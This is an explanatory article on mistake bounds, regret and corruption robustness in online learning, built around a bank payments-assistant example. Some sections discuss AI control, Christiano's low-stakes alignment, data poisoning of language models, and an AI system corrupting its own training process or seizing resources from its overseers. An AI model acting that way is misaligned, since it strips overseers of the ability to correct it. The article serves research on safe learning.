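# How robust learning algorithms are to mistakes during training and to corrupted data

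## Mistakes, corrupted data and what robustness means

A learning algorithm, or learner, is a program that turns data or feedback into a rule for making decisions. Spam filters, fraud detectors and language models are built this way because nobody knows how to write a good enough rule by hand. During training, learners make wrong decisions before they have learned better ones, and some of the data they learn from is wrong. A learner is robust to the extent that it does little harm during training and arrives at a good rule despite the faults in its data.

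### The parts of a learner

The *Introduction* to the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning defines a model as a program whose adjustable parameters have been set, and the learning algorithm as the "meta-program" that uses data to set them. A training example is an input together with a label, the answer the model ought to give. A loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the training examples. A model can do well on those examples by memorising them, so developers judge it on others they have held back, called the test set. Feedback is a broader term than label, and may be the full correct answer, a bare "right" or "wrong", a score, or a customer's complaint.

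An imaginary bank uses an assistant to approve or block payments, and the assistant makes 10,000 decisions a day. Human reviewers label a random 1% of these decisions, or 100 a day, and every night the bank retrains the assistant on the labels it has. The reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, so about five of each day's 100 labels are false. Most of the assistant's wrong decisions cost at most 100 dollars, which the bank can refund, but a few transfers go to places from which no bank can recall them.

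The bank could instead have used batch training, in which developers fit a model to a fixed dataset, deploy it, and stop training it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a cat door with a camera, which the maker installs in a customer's home and never updates. In online training, the learner keeps learning while in use. It receives an input, makes a decision, and only then gets feedback, which it uses to improve later decisions. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's 2026 foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) describes training and testing as interleaved, and notes that the theory allows the data to come from any source, even a hostile one. The usual measure of performance in online learning is regret, which is how much worse the learner did over the whole run than the best fixed rule would have done.

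Real systems lie at various points between the two. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most providers of language models train on static datasets and release a new model every few months. Their company, Cursor, which makes a code editor, needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its code-completion model to users and collect the data for the next step. For safety, the number of decisions made during this delay matters more than its length in hours. The latency, k, is the number of decisions a learner makes between an event and the end of the retraining that takes the event into account. It can be as high as 10,000 for the payments assistant, which is a full day's work, and is infinite for the cat door.

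### How mistakes and corruption feed each other

A mistake is a wrong decision by the learner, while corruption is a fault in the training data or the feedback, whether deliberate or accidental. For example, the assistant makes a mistake if it approves a payment to a thief, and the feedback is corrupt if a reviewer then marks that approval as correct. The corruption rate, η, is the fraction of training examples that are corrupt. For the bank, η = 0.05.

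The everyday word "error" covers both, and textbooks give it yet another meaning. In Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, as in most of the field, "training error" is the average loss on the training set,

R_emp = (1/n) Σ l(xᵢ, yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where n is the number of examples, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to input xᵢ, yᵢ is the label and l is the loss. The chapter contrasts it with generalization error, the average loss on fresh examples from the same source. Neither number counts the wrong decisions a learner made while it was learning. With corrupt labels a low training error is not even good news. A model that reproduces all 100 of last night's labels, the five false ones included, has a training error of zero, while a model that is right about every payment disagrees with five labels and scores 5%. A test set does not settle the matter if the same reviewers labelled it, since the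 perfect model would lose five points there too.

Corrupted data does harm by causing later mistakes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives an example from Composer, a coding agent that Cursor retrains on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid tool call, so a broken call never earned a bad score, while a valid attempt that failed did. Training therefore pushed the model towards broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and scoring them as failures. The corruption came from missing examples rather than false labels, which made it harder to spot than a wrong answer, because nobody can find it by checking the examples that remain.

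A learner can correct its mistakes only if the feedback it receives is accurate. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) gives the example of a learner that forecasts rain for a place with no weather records. Its early forecasts are poor, and feedback after a wrong one is especially useful because it concerns the kind of day the learner cannot yet predict. A false label therefore does the most damage after a wrong forecast, since it reinforces a mistake that a correct label would have helped correct.

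How long a mistake lasts depends heavily on how much feedback there is. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, considers a learner that gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions. One mistake in a theorem then corresponds to about 100 bad decisions, because on average 99 go unreviewed before one is corrected. The bank also reviews 1% of decisions. If the assistant wrongly approves a certain kind of payment that comes in 20 times a day, it will take five days on average before a reviewer sees one. Because the reviewer is right only 95% of the time, the expected number of bad decisions by the first correct label is 1/(0.01 × 0.95), or about 105, assuming one correct label is enough to change the rule. At 100 dollars each, the mistakes add up to about 10,500 dollars, which the bank can refund. If a transfer is irrecoverable, even a prompt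 and correct review can only improve the next decision, not recover the money.

A frozen model has no such limit. Arbital points out that if developers train a system for a month and then release a static version, any gap in the training data can produce the same mistake over and over, and nobody can prove a bound on the total number of mistakes without both feedback and continued learning. A bank therefore gets no bound if it reviews everything but never retrains its model, or if it retrains every night without any feedback.

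Mistakes can also spoil the data. Cesa-Bianchi mentions a spam filter that gets user feedback only on the emails it lets through. Similarly, if the bank's reviewers looked only at approved payments, the assistant could keep blocking honest customers for years without any label showing the error. The textbook's chapter on distribution shift describes a worse case in predictive policing: the model sends more patrols to a neighbourhood, the patrols find more crime there, and the new records lead the model to send still more. The dataset as a whole is misleading, even though each record may be accurate. The bank picks payments for review at random, which is an easy way to protect against this.

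### Three properties that share the name "robust"

Someone who calls a learner robust may mean that its final rule is good despite corruption, that it recovers quickly, or that it never makes some particular mistake. Guaranteeing one of these does not guarantee the others, as a few deliberately crude versions of the payments assistant show. Each version sorts payments into kinds, such as gift-card purchases or first payments to a new shop, and keeps one verdict for each kind, approve or block. The verdict is "approve" until a kind has any labels.

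Suppose the first version adopts, for each kind, the verdict that most of the labels so far support. If a kind collects 1,000 labels in a year and 200 of them are false, the verdict at the end of the year is still right, no matter when the false ones arrived. But if the false labels are the first 200, because a new reviewer misread the instructions, the verdict stays wrong until 201 correct labels outvote them. At 1,000 labels a year, this takes more than ten weeks. A learner's recovery time is the amount of clean training it needs, once corruption stops, to match a model trained without any corruption. Here, recovery takes about as long as the corruption lasted.

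A version that follows only the latest label for each kind recovers at once, since one correct review fixes its verdict on that kind after any amount of bad data. Its final rule is poor because a single wrong review also changes the verdict. With η = 0.05, about one labelled kind in twenty has a wrong verdict on any given night, and ten more years of data would not lower that rate.

Both of these versions will approve the first irrecoverable transfer to a thief if it is of a kind they have not seen before. The last version blocks every irrecoverable transfer, whatever the labels. For all other payments, it takes its verdicts from the first night's 100 reviews and never changes them. It therefore cannot approve an irrecoverable transfer to a thief, which is the mistake the bank fears most. But the false labels from the first night affect its verdicts permanently, so its final rule is unsound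 and it never recovers. It also turns away honest customers who want to make irrecoverable transfers.

Researchers study this third property under the name of safe exploration. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, observed that a badly chosen action can destroy a learning agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave, and that engineers often deal with this by hard-coding an override, such as making a robot helicopter climb automatically when it gets too near the ground. They argued that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand. The bank can list the transfers it cannot recall, but the operator of a power grid may not be able to write such a list.

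A designer can trade the properties against each other. If the assistant takes the majority of the last 11 labels for each kind, six sound reviews are enough to undo any run of bad ones, and independent slips at a rate of 5% will produce a wrong majority only about six times in a million. That low error rate depends on the slips being independent. Six false labels in a row from one confused or bribed reviewer will flip the verdict, though they would hardly have moved the slow majority over 1,000 labels. Whether a learner is robust therefore depends on the sort of corruption it faces, and a claim that gives only the percentage of corrupted labels is incomplete.

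### Where corruption comes from

Much of the corruption in training data is ordinary human inconsistency. Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says these judgments depend on the instructions, the annotator's expertise and fatigue, and the design of the interface, among other things, and warns that labels drift over time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives evidence that dismissing a few careless annotators would not solve this, because the typical annotator in two widely used datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, was routinely inconsistent across similar prompts. Not all of this variation is corruption, though. One user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too long, and a corruption rate has no clear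 meaning when no answer is the correct one.

Answer keys can be wrong as well. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics questions, reports incorrect and inconsistent keys in the data intended for reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for matching the key. The developers had another model attempt each question and accepted the key if its answer matched. One attempt confirmed about 80% of the dataset, and four further attempts confirmed another 8%. The keys for the remaining 12% are not necessarily wrong, because the other model may have failed to answer a hard question correctly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that faults in two older question sets, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, had spread to later benchmarks that copied the labels unchanged.

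Automated tests usually take the place of an answer key for programming tasks, and many of these tests are faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from a well-known set of 500. Three experts had approved each problem before its release, yet 59.4% of the 138 had material flaws in their tests or descriptions. The auditors had picked problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, so the figure does not apply to the whole set, but the roughly 82 flawed problems are still 16% of it. In a later audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the successor set, SWE-Bench Pro, was broken. Some tests were so strict that they rejected correct programs, and others checked so little that unfinished work passed. Both sets are used to evaluate models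 rather than train them. But in reinforcement learning, the verifier, the program or model that marks a learner's output right or wrong, is very often a similar set of tests, so flaws in the tests lead to wrong rewards.

Finally, some corruption is deliberate. A poisoned example is one that somebody plants to change what the learner learns. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to compromise language models of every size they tested.

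### The order of work

Whoever has to decide whether a training scheme can withstand all this will save effort by taking the questions in a certain order.

1. Sort the mistakes. At the bank, refundable payments go on one side and irrecoverable transfers on the other. The refundable side is what *Low stakes alignment* calls low stakes, a situation in which no small number of decisions matters much. Irrecoverable transfers need prevention, since no speed of learning will help them.
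2. Bound the mistakes that remain. The review rate, the latency and the cost of a single mistake give a first figure, as in the calculation of the 105 bad approvals.
3. Find the theoretical limit. For a given kind and rate of corruption there is a level of accuracy that no learner can beat, and anyone who promises more has assumed a milder kind.
4. Certify what is possible to certify. A certificate is a proof that a given prediction would stay the same if up to a stated number of training examples had been different.
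5. Measure the rest. Put known amounts of corruption into training, record the damage at each dose, then stop and see how much clean training the learner needs to recover.
6. Judge the scheme as a whole, by comparing what it requires of its learner with what the bounds, proofs and measurements have established about that learner.

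## Mistakes that can be left to later correction

When a bank can refund a payment, a wrong decision about it matters only for how much it adds to the year's losses. Researchers in online learning have proved limits on such totals. According to Blum's 1998 survey, *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, one of the field's main lessons is that these limits can be very tight without any statistical assumption about the data.

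### Counting mistakes without assumptions about the data

Suppose the bank's analysts write down 1,024 candidate rules, and one of them is right about every payment, though nobody knows which. Suppose also, for the moment, that every payment gets a correct label at once. The halving algorithm puts each payment to a vote among the candidate rules, follows the majority, and then strikes out every rule that the label shows to be wrong. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules go. After M mistakes, at most N/2^M of the original N rules remain. The right rule is always one of them, so N/2^M is at least 1, and

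M ≤ log₂ N.

For 1,024 rules, that means ten mistakes at most, over any number of payments in any order. The tenth may come in the first week or the fifth year. In a 2025 lecture on online learning, Blum points out that it makes no sense here to ask how much data the learner needs to converge. The learner may see the same payment over and over and learn nothing, but then it makes no mistakes either.

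A single false label can make halving fail. If a reviewer marks an honest payment as theft, halving removes every rule that would have approved it, including the right one, even if the vote itself was correct. The remaining rules all have some flaw, and accurate labels remove them one by one until no rule is left to vote, as Littlestone and Warmuth observed in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1992). The learner could start again from the full list each time it runs out. Blum's lecture limits the mistakes under this approach to log₂ N × (m + 1), where N is the number of rules and m is the number of times the best rule disagrees with the labels. With m = 20 the limit is 210, because each restart discards everything the learner knew.

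Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy was to lower a rule's standing instead of striking it out. In their weighted majority algorithm, every rule starts with a weight of 1, the learner follows the side with more total weight, and a rule that disagrees with the label loses part of its weight, for instance half. The proof for that case, as Blum gives it, takes only a few lines. If the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and cutting that part in half removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes the total is at most N(3/4)^M. The best rule still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total cannot be less than that, so

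(1/2)^m ≤ N(3/4)^M, which gives M ≤ (m + log₂ N)/log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(m + log₂ N).

With 1,024 rules, the best of which disagrees with 20 labels (m = 20), the learner makes at most about 72 mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth wrote that "No single inconsistency can eliminate a function," and each false label adds at most 2.41 to the bound. But M counts the learner's disagreements with the labels, and the bank cares about decisions that were actually wrong. If the best rule's 20 disagreements all come from false labels, the learner may have agreed with all 20 of those labels and also made 72 mistakes on correct ones, so the limit on wrong decisions is 92.

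The factor of 2.41 becomes a problem when corruption never stops. At the bank's corruption rate of 5%, even the right rule disagrees with one label in twenty, and the bound allows the learner to disagree with 12% of them. The learner can remove most of this excess by drawing one rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and following that rule's recommendation. An enemy who can arrange for slightly more than half of the weight to be wrong every time makes a plain vote fail every time, but a random draw fail only about half the time. Blum's bound for this randomised version is 1.39m + 2 ln N expected mistakes, or about 42 in the example. A gentler penalty brings the factor on m as close to 1 as the designer likes, but makes the second term larger. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) shows that the best randomised learner makes, on average, half as many mistakes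 as the best deterministic one, up to negligible terms.

Thieves change their methods, so the right rule may also change. Plain weighted majority is slow to adapt because, like the assistant that counted all labels since the beginning, it gives old evidence as much weight as new. If each mistake halves a rule's weight, a rule that has been wrong 200 times has a weight of 2^−200, and the current favourite must be wrong about 200 times before the two weights are level. Littlestone and Warmuth proposed a variant with a floor, in which the learner stops cutting a weight once it has fallen to a set fraction of the average. With the same penalty and a floor of a quarter of the average, their theorem allows about 67 mistakes after each change of the right rule, plus about five for every false label, no matter how long the old rule was in favour. The floor speeds up recovery but roughly doubles the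 number of mistakes allowed per false label.

### Regret

Once no rule is perfect, it is more convenient to bound the difference between the learner's losses and the best rule's. Over T decisions, the regret is

R = Σ ℓₜ(learner) − minᵢ Σ ℓₜ(i),

where ℓₜ(i) is the loss that rule i would have suffered on decision t, between 0 and 1. With no assumptions about the data, the best guarantee anyone can give is of order √(T log N). For 1,000 rules and a million decisions this comes to about 2,600, or roughly a quarter of a percent of the decisions, and the percentage keeps falling as T grows.

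Christiano's Arbital essay *Online guarantees and AI control* contrasts the online guarantee with the one from batch training, which holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Christiano considers the batch guarantee almost impossible to use rigorously in practice, because a system normally meets different conditions after training. The online guarantee is also limited, because it only compares the system with a given class of rules. If all 1,000 rules miss a certain fraud, the assistant can miss it forever and still have zero regret.

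Regret also depends on the kind of feedback. From one label on a payment, the assistant can tell what each of the 1,000 rules would have got right or wrong, including those it did not follow, which is why regret depends on the number of rules, N, only through its logarithm. If the bank is instead choosing among 1,000 wordings for a fraud warning, and sees only how a customer reacts to the wording it sent, it has to try each one to learn how good it is. The regret then generally grows in proportion to the number of options.

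### A fixed budget of corruption

A bound that holds for any data is needlessly weak when most of the data is uncorrupted. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) studies an intermediate case. The true losses come from a fixed source, but an adversary may alter what the learner sees, up to a total corruption of C. Each round adds the largest change made to any rule's loss to this total, so one flipped label adds 1. The learner doesn't know C or the gap Δ, the difference in average loss between the best rule and the second best. If the best rule misjudges 2% of payments and the second best misjudges 12%, then Δ = 0.1.

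Without corruption, the optimal regret is of order log N/Δ. It takes about log N/Δ² rounds to tell the best rule from its nearest rival, and each round spent on the rival costs Δ. Amir and colleagues proved that corruption adds only a term of order C:

regret of order log N/Δ + C.

This result was not obvious, because a few bad rounds early on might have misled the learner for much longer than they lasted. The main step in the argument is to show that corruption can change the measured difference between the learner and the best rule by at most 2C over the whole run. No learner can do better than order C. Suppose there are two rules, one always right and one always wrong. The adversary can make them look identical for the first C rounds, so the learner can only guess and makes C/2 mistakes on average.

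Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proved a bound that looks better,

regret of order log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ),

and showed that no learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor. For N = 1,000, Δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, log N/Δ is about 69. Ignoring constants, Amir and colleagues' bound comes to about 1,070 and Ito's to about 330.

The results do not conflict, because the two papers define regret differently. Amir and colleagues count the true losses, while Ito counts the losses after the adversary has altered them. The two kinds of regret can differ by up to 2C, which is more than enough to explain the gap. According to Ito, the altered losses are appropriate when the corruption changes what really happens, for instance because someone has tampered with the experts' predictions, and the true losses when it changes only what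 the learner observes. A false label does not change who stole the money, so the bank should plan with 1,070. Anyone relying on such figures should also check the constant factors they leave out. The simplest theorem of Amir and colleagues, for a learner that knows Δ, has a factor of 4 on both terms, which gives about 4,300. Ito's has factors of 100 and 10, which gives about 9,600.

The budget C is meant for corruption that follows a pattern. Independent errors do much less harm because they affect all the rules alike. If reviewers flip 5% of labels at random, the observed gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.09, and the regret in true losses rises only from about 69 to about 85, no matter how many false labels accumulate. Counting the same errors toward C would add 1,000 to it for every 200 days of reviews.

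Small differences between algorithms matter a great deal. Amir and colleagues compared two versions of weighted majority that perform almost equally well on clean data. One recomputes its weights in each round from the sum of all past losses. The other adjusts its current weights by steps that shrink over time, so the earliest rounds have the most influence. With early corruption, the second version's regret grows to order C/Δ, which is 10,000 in the example. Retraining a network from scratch on all the data is closer to the first version, while continuing to adjust an existing network with ever smaller steps is closer to the second.

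*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) describes how standard methods for learners that see only the result of the option they chose have the same weakness as halving. They drop options that look bad, so a little corruption can make them drop the best one. The paper's algorithm never drops an option permanently. It works in stages of increasing length, tries even the poor-looking options a few times in each stage, and bases its estimates on the previous stage alone. With K options, the damage from corruption is then at most of order KC, and the factor of K would be absent if the learner saw the result of every option.

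### Low stakes and retraining

Christiano's post *Low stakes alignment* carries these ideas over to AI systems in general. It compares a system with an aligned model, meaning one that makes the decisions its overseers would want. Let Uₜ(y) be the value the overseers can expect if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned model makes every decision after that. Let ρ be the largest difference that a single output can make to this value, and k the latency. The goal is to come within order

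ρk√T

of the value that an aligned model would have achieved over T decisions. The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining catches up with it, and the stakes are low if this is small compared with everything at stake.

Christiano's main claim is that in this setting nobody has to foresee how the inputs will change. When a new sort of payment appears, the assistant handles it badly at first, but the new payments then enter the training data and the next version handles them better. Each wrong decision does little harm, so the whole period of adjustment does little harm too. The formal argument starts with an imaginary run in which the aligned model makes every decision, then replaces its decisions with the real system's one at a time, beginning with the first. The shortfall from each replacement is Uₜ for the aligned model's output minus Uₜ for the system's. The total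 shortfall is the sum of these differences, which makes it a regret. Gradient descent, the usual method of training by small steps that reduce the loss, has a regret of order √T on any sequence of inputs, provided the loss is convex.

The term "low stakes" can mislead. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every large change takes thousands of small steps. An AI system could still do enormous harm there if people did not understand the steps, because each one would look harmless and retraining corrects only what the feedback identifies as wrong.

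At the bank, T decisions can lose at most ρT, so the limit of ρk√T is informative only when T exceeds k². With nightly retraining, k is 10,000, so T must exceed 100 million decisions, which takes 27 years. With hourly retraining, k falls to about 417, and T exceeds k² after about 17 days. It would still take a hundred times that long, or nearly five years, for the limit to fall to an average of a tenth of ρ per decision.

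Standard results on delayed feedback are far less pessimistic. Orabona derives a regret of order √(kT) for a constant delay of k rounds, and Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, trace this rate to work by Weinberger and Ordentlich in 2002. The rate can be obtained by running k copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy makes every k-th decision. By the time a copy's turn comes again, the feedback on its last decision has arrived, so the delay does not affect it. Each copy makes T/k decisions with a regret of order √(T/k), so the total regret of the k copies is of order k√(T/k) = √(kT).

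By this measure T only has to exceed k, which takes the bank one day if it retrains nightly. Over a year of 3.65 million decisions, √(kT) is about 191,000, or 5% of them, while k√T is about 19 million, which is more than the total number of decisions and so is no use to the bank. Christiano worked through only the case k = 1 and expected longer delays to behave much the same. A learner that achieves √(kT) also meets the weaker goal, so the argument still holds. But someone who used ρk√T to plan a retraining schedule would wrongly conclude that nightly retraining is hopeless.

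### The cost of sparse review

All these bounds assume feedback on every decision, but the bank reviews only 1% of them. In Arbital's terms, there are then about 100 bad decisions for each one corrected, so a limit of 72 mistakes allows about 7,200 wrong payments. At up to 100 dollars each, these could total 720,000 dollars.

For bounds that grow with √T the price is lower. Let q be the review rate. The learner in effect plays a shorter game of qT decisions, with a regret of order √(qT), and the decisions nobody reviewed multiply this by 1/q. The result is √(T/q), ten times the regret with full review instead of a hundred times. Adding the delay to the same calculation gives a regret of order

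√(T(k + 1/q)).

The bank would reduce its worst-case regret more by retraining more often than by reviewing more payments. With nightly retraining, the terms in the bracket are k = 10,000 and 1/q = 100, so the worst-case regret for a year is about 192,000. Reviewing every payment would lower it only to 191,000, while retraining every hour with the same few reviewers would lower it to about 43,000.

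That comparison covers the worst case, in which all the traffic is one type of fraud. If a type of payment arrives only 20 times a day, the model makes 20 decisions about it between retrainings, but an average of 100 such payments pass before a reviewer sees one. More reviews would help in that case, while faster retraining would hardly matter.

Even when every answer gets some random review, a single mistaken belief can also cause thousands of wrong answers before a reviewer finds it. In an example on Arbital, a system must say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the overseer asks the same question about each half of the range, tests whether the answers are consistent, picks one half at random, and repeats the process until a single number is left, which a person can check. If the system is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, its final answer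 is wrong every time, but the check reaches the number 1 only once in 8,000 attempts. Christiano concludes that a scheme needs a way to direct reviews to the cases most likely to surprise the learner.

### Whether neural networks obey such bounds

The proofs for gradient descent require a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, so every downhill path leads to the lowest point. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. The counting arguments apply to any finite set of rules, but for neural networks the bounds are too large to be useful. According to Blum's lecture, a learner makes at most b mistakes in learning a rule that takes b bits to write down. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, that bound is 16 billion mistakes. The learner would also have to keep a weight for every possible network.

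Christiano still expects a similar bound to hold, though he acknowledges that his reasons are heuristic. If gradient descent cannot find the best possible network, this limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Anyone who proposes a way to train an aligned model must also already explain why that model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and *Low stakes alignment* argues that this is nearly all the bound requires. The experiments Christiano knew of were broadly consistent with the theory, and he promises to change his mind if later ones are not.

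The first reason is persuasive about fairness but does not limit the damage, since a bank loses the same amount of money even if a rival's assistant would have learned just as slowly. Christiano also admits that nobody can compute Uₜ exactly, because the right decision may depend on facts that emerge years later. He settles for doing as well as an aligned model in expectation.

Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control*, proved a regret bound for gradient descent on deep networks. The proof keeps the parameters close to their random starting values, where the loss is nearly convex, and this works only if the layers are extremely wide. The required width grows with the 36th power of the number of arbitrary examples the network must be able to fit. For ten examples, that is at least 10^36 units per layer, ignoring constant factors.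 The theorem shows that such bounds are possible for deep networks, but it applies only to networks too wide to build.

Christiano's argument also relies on the network staying able to learn, which recent evidence gives some reason to doubt. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how fast it learned. The larger models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse. The decline began after the first cycle in the smallest models and after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters. Increasing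 model size delayed the decline, with diminishing returns. The decline also appeared when the researchers mixed the languages instead of switching between them.

This finding is evidence against the assumption that one network can keep adapting at the same speed forever. It does not suggest that nightly retraining will soon fail, because these models are small by current standards and the 83-million-parameter one was trained on about 280 billion tokens before it began to decline. Developers can avoid the problem by occasionally starting with a fresh network, which they must then train from scratch. How fast real networks recover from corruption has to be measured separately.

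### A test for a single kind of mistake

The bank can leave a kind of mistake to later correction if it can afford the losses up to the correction and if the mistake cannot stop the correction from coming. A rough estimate of the losses is

L × (1/(q(1 − η)) + k′),

where L is the largest loss from one decision, q the review rate, η the corruption rate, and k′ the number of decisions of this kind between the decisive review and the end of the next retraining. The first term in the bracket is the familiar figure of 105 decisions. It is an average, and about one time in twenty the wait will be more than three times as long. If the assistant needs six correct labels before it changes its verdict, as a safeguard against false ones, the wait is about six times as long.

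| Mistake | Largest single loss | Wrong decisions before correction | Can it damage the correction process? | Leave it to correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving stolen gift-card purchases, 20 a day | 100 dollars | Up to about 125 | No | Yes, at a cost of about 12,500 dollars |
| Approving 3,000 such purchases in a six-hour burst | 100 dollars | 3,000 with nightly retraining, about 600 with hourly | No | Only if the bank can bear 300,000 dollars, or 60,000 with hourly retraining |
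| Approving an irrecoverable transfer to a thief | The whole transfer | One is enough | No | No |
| Blocking the bank's own payment to the firm that supplies its reviewers | A late fee | No limit once the reviews stop | Yes | No |

The last row is the easiest to overlook because the mistake does trivial direct harm. No bound holds once feedback or retraining is lost, and Christiano explicitly counts a situation as low stakes only if AI systems cannot corrupt the training process quickly, or seize resources from the people who run it. The bank therefore has to prevent any kind of mistake that could change who reviews the decisions, which decisions the reviewers see, what they write down, or whether the retraining runs, however little immediate harm it does. For instance, the bank could have the assistant ask a trusted person first.

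## Preventing mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 payments the bank's assistant handles each day are irrecoverable transfers. A learner with an excellent regret bound could still ruin the bank by mishandling them. A regret of √T allows 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and if losing a whole transfer counts as one mistake, all 1,000 could be lost transfers. The total number of irreparable mistakes, or catastrophes, has to stay close to zero over the whole run, and a low average does not ensure that.

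### Why trial and error cannot help

A learner cannot safely find out by experiment which actions are fatal. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 in every round as long as the learner keeps choosing it. The other leads to a trap, a state with a reward of 0 that the learner can never leave. In a second possible world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The learner has to act before it has any evidence of which world it is in, so whatever it does, it risks the trap in at least one of them.

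In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and describe how most theory avoids it. Some results assume that the world resets after every attempt, or that the learner can get from any state to any other. Others compare the learner with a good policy that starts from the learner's current state. By that measure, a learner in Hell has no regret, because no policy could do better there. Kosoy points out that learners designed for such measures eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

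Without these assumptions, the learner must either know in advance what is dangerous or get help from someone who does. The bank knows which transfers it cannot reverse, but not which of them go to thieves, so the assistant will have to ask for help.

### Answering only when certain

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out a framework for learners that may answer "I don't know". A possibly hostile environment picks each input. If the learner gives an answer, it must be correct to within a set tolerance, and a single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. If the learner says "I don't know", it sees the correct answer. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed bound, and the probability of a failed run must stay below a chosen limit.

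For a finite list of rules, the simplest such learner is the enumeration algorithm. It answers only when all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise it asks for the correct answer and removes every rule that the answer contradicts. Because the rules disagreed, each request removes at least one, so N rules lead to at most N − 1 requests. If one of 1,024 rules is right, the enumeration algorithm makes no mistakes but may need 1,023 requests, while the halving algorithm may make up to 10 mistakes.

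*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives an example that shows where the difference comes from. In the bank version, each of the 1,024 rules names one account as the thief's and approves all the others. A learner that approves every account until it makes a mistake makes only one, because paying the thief reveals which rule is correct. A cautious learner has to ask about every new account, because one of the remaining rules always rejects it. At 20 dollars a request, 1,023 requests cost about 20,000 dollars, which is little compared with a large transfer. But with a million rules, the cautious learner may need about a million requests, while halving still makes at most 20 mistakes.

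A cautious learner can make far fewer requests when the rules it is learning have some structure. In an example by Li and colleagues, an agent looks for the lowest-cost route through a network. The cost of each link is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent does not know the weights. Once it has crossed links with features (1,1,1) and (1,0,0), at costs of 3 and 1, it can work out that a link with features (0,1,1) costs 2 without crossing it. With d features, d requests are enough. An agent that simply picks weights to fit its data may instead take a worse route forever, because the costs it observes on that route never contradict those weights.

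Tolerating even one mistake greatly reduces the number of requests. Sayedi and colleagues describe a learner that follows the majority if fewer than √N rules disagree (32 for the bank) and asks otherwise. Each request then removes at least 32 rules, so the learner asks at most 32 times before its first mistake. After that mistake, fewer than 32 rules remain, and enumeration can handle them with fewer than 32 further requests. A more careful choice of threshold lowers the total from about 64 to √(2N), or about 45. With four mistakes allowed, 20 requests are enough. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats the version that allows no mistakes as the extreme case in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and a request a finite one. The bank could tolerate mistakes on transfers it has insured, but not where a single loss would be fatal.

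### When the mentor's answers can be false

The enumeration algorithm assumes that every reply is correct. Suppose only two rules are left, the right one and one that approves all large transfers to law firms. They disagree about a transfer, so the assistant asks its mentor, a trusted member of staff, who wrongly says "approve". The algorithm then discards the right rule. With only one rule left, no disagreement is possible, so the assistant never asks again and approves every large transfer to a law firm. It also receives no more labels, since in this framework it sees the correct answer only when it asks. Halving is just as likely to discard the right rule, but it keeps receiving labels and eventually runs out of rules, which at least reveals that something went wrong.

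*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) traces the problem to letting one request permanently settle the answer to an input, which does not work if labels are noisy. Li and colleagues handled some kinds of random noise by asking repeatedly. To estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads to within 0.05, with 99% confidence, their learner asks about 1,060 times instead of once. This works because each toss is independent. Li and colleagues left a general method for adding noise tolerance as an open problem.

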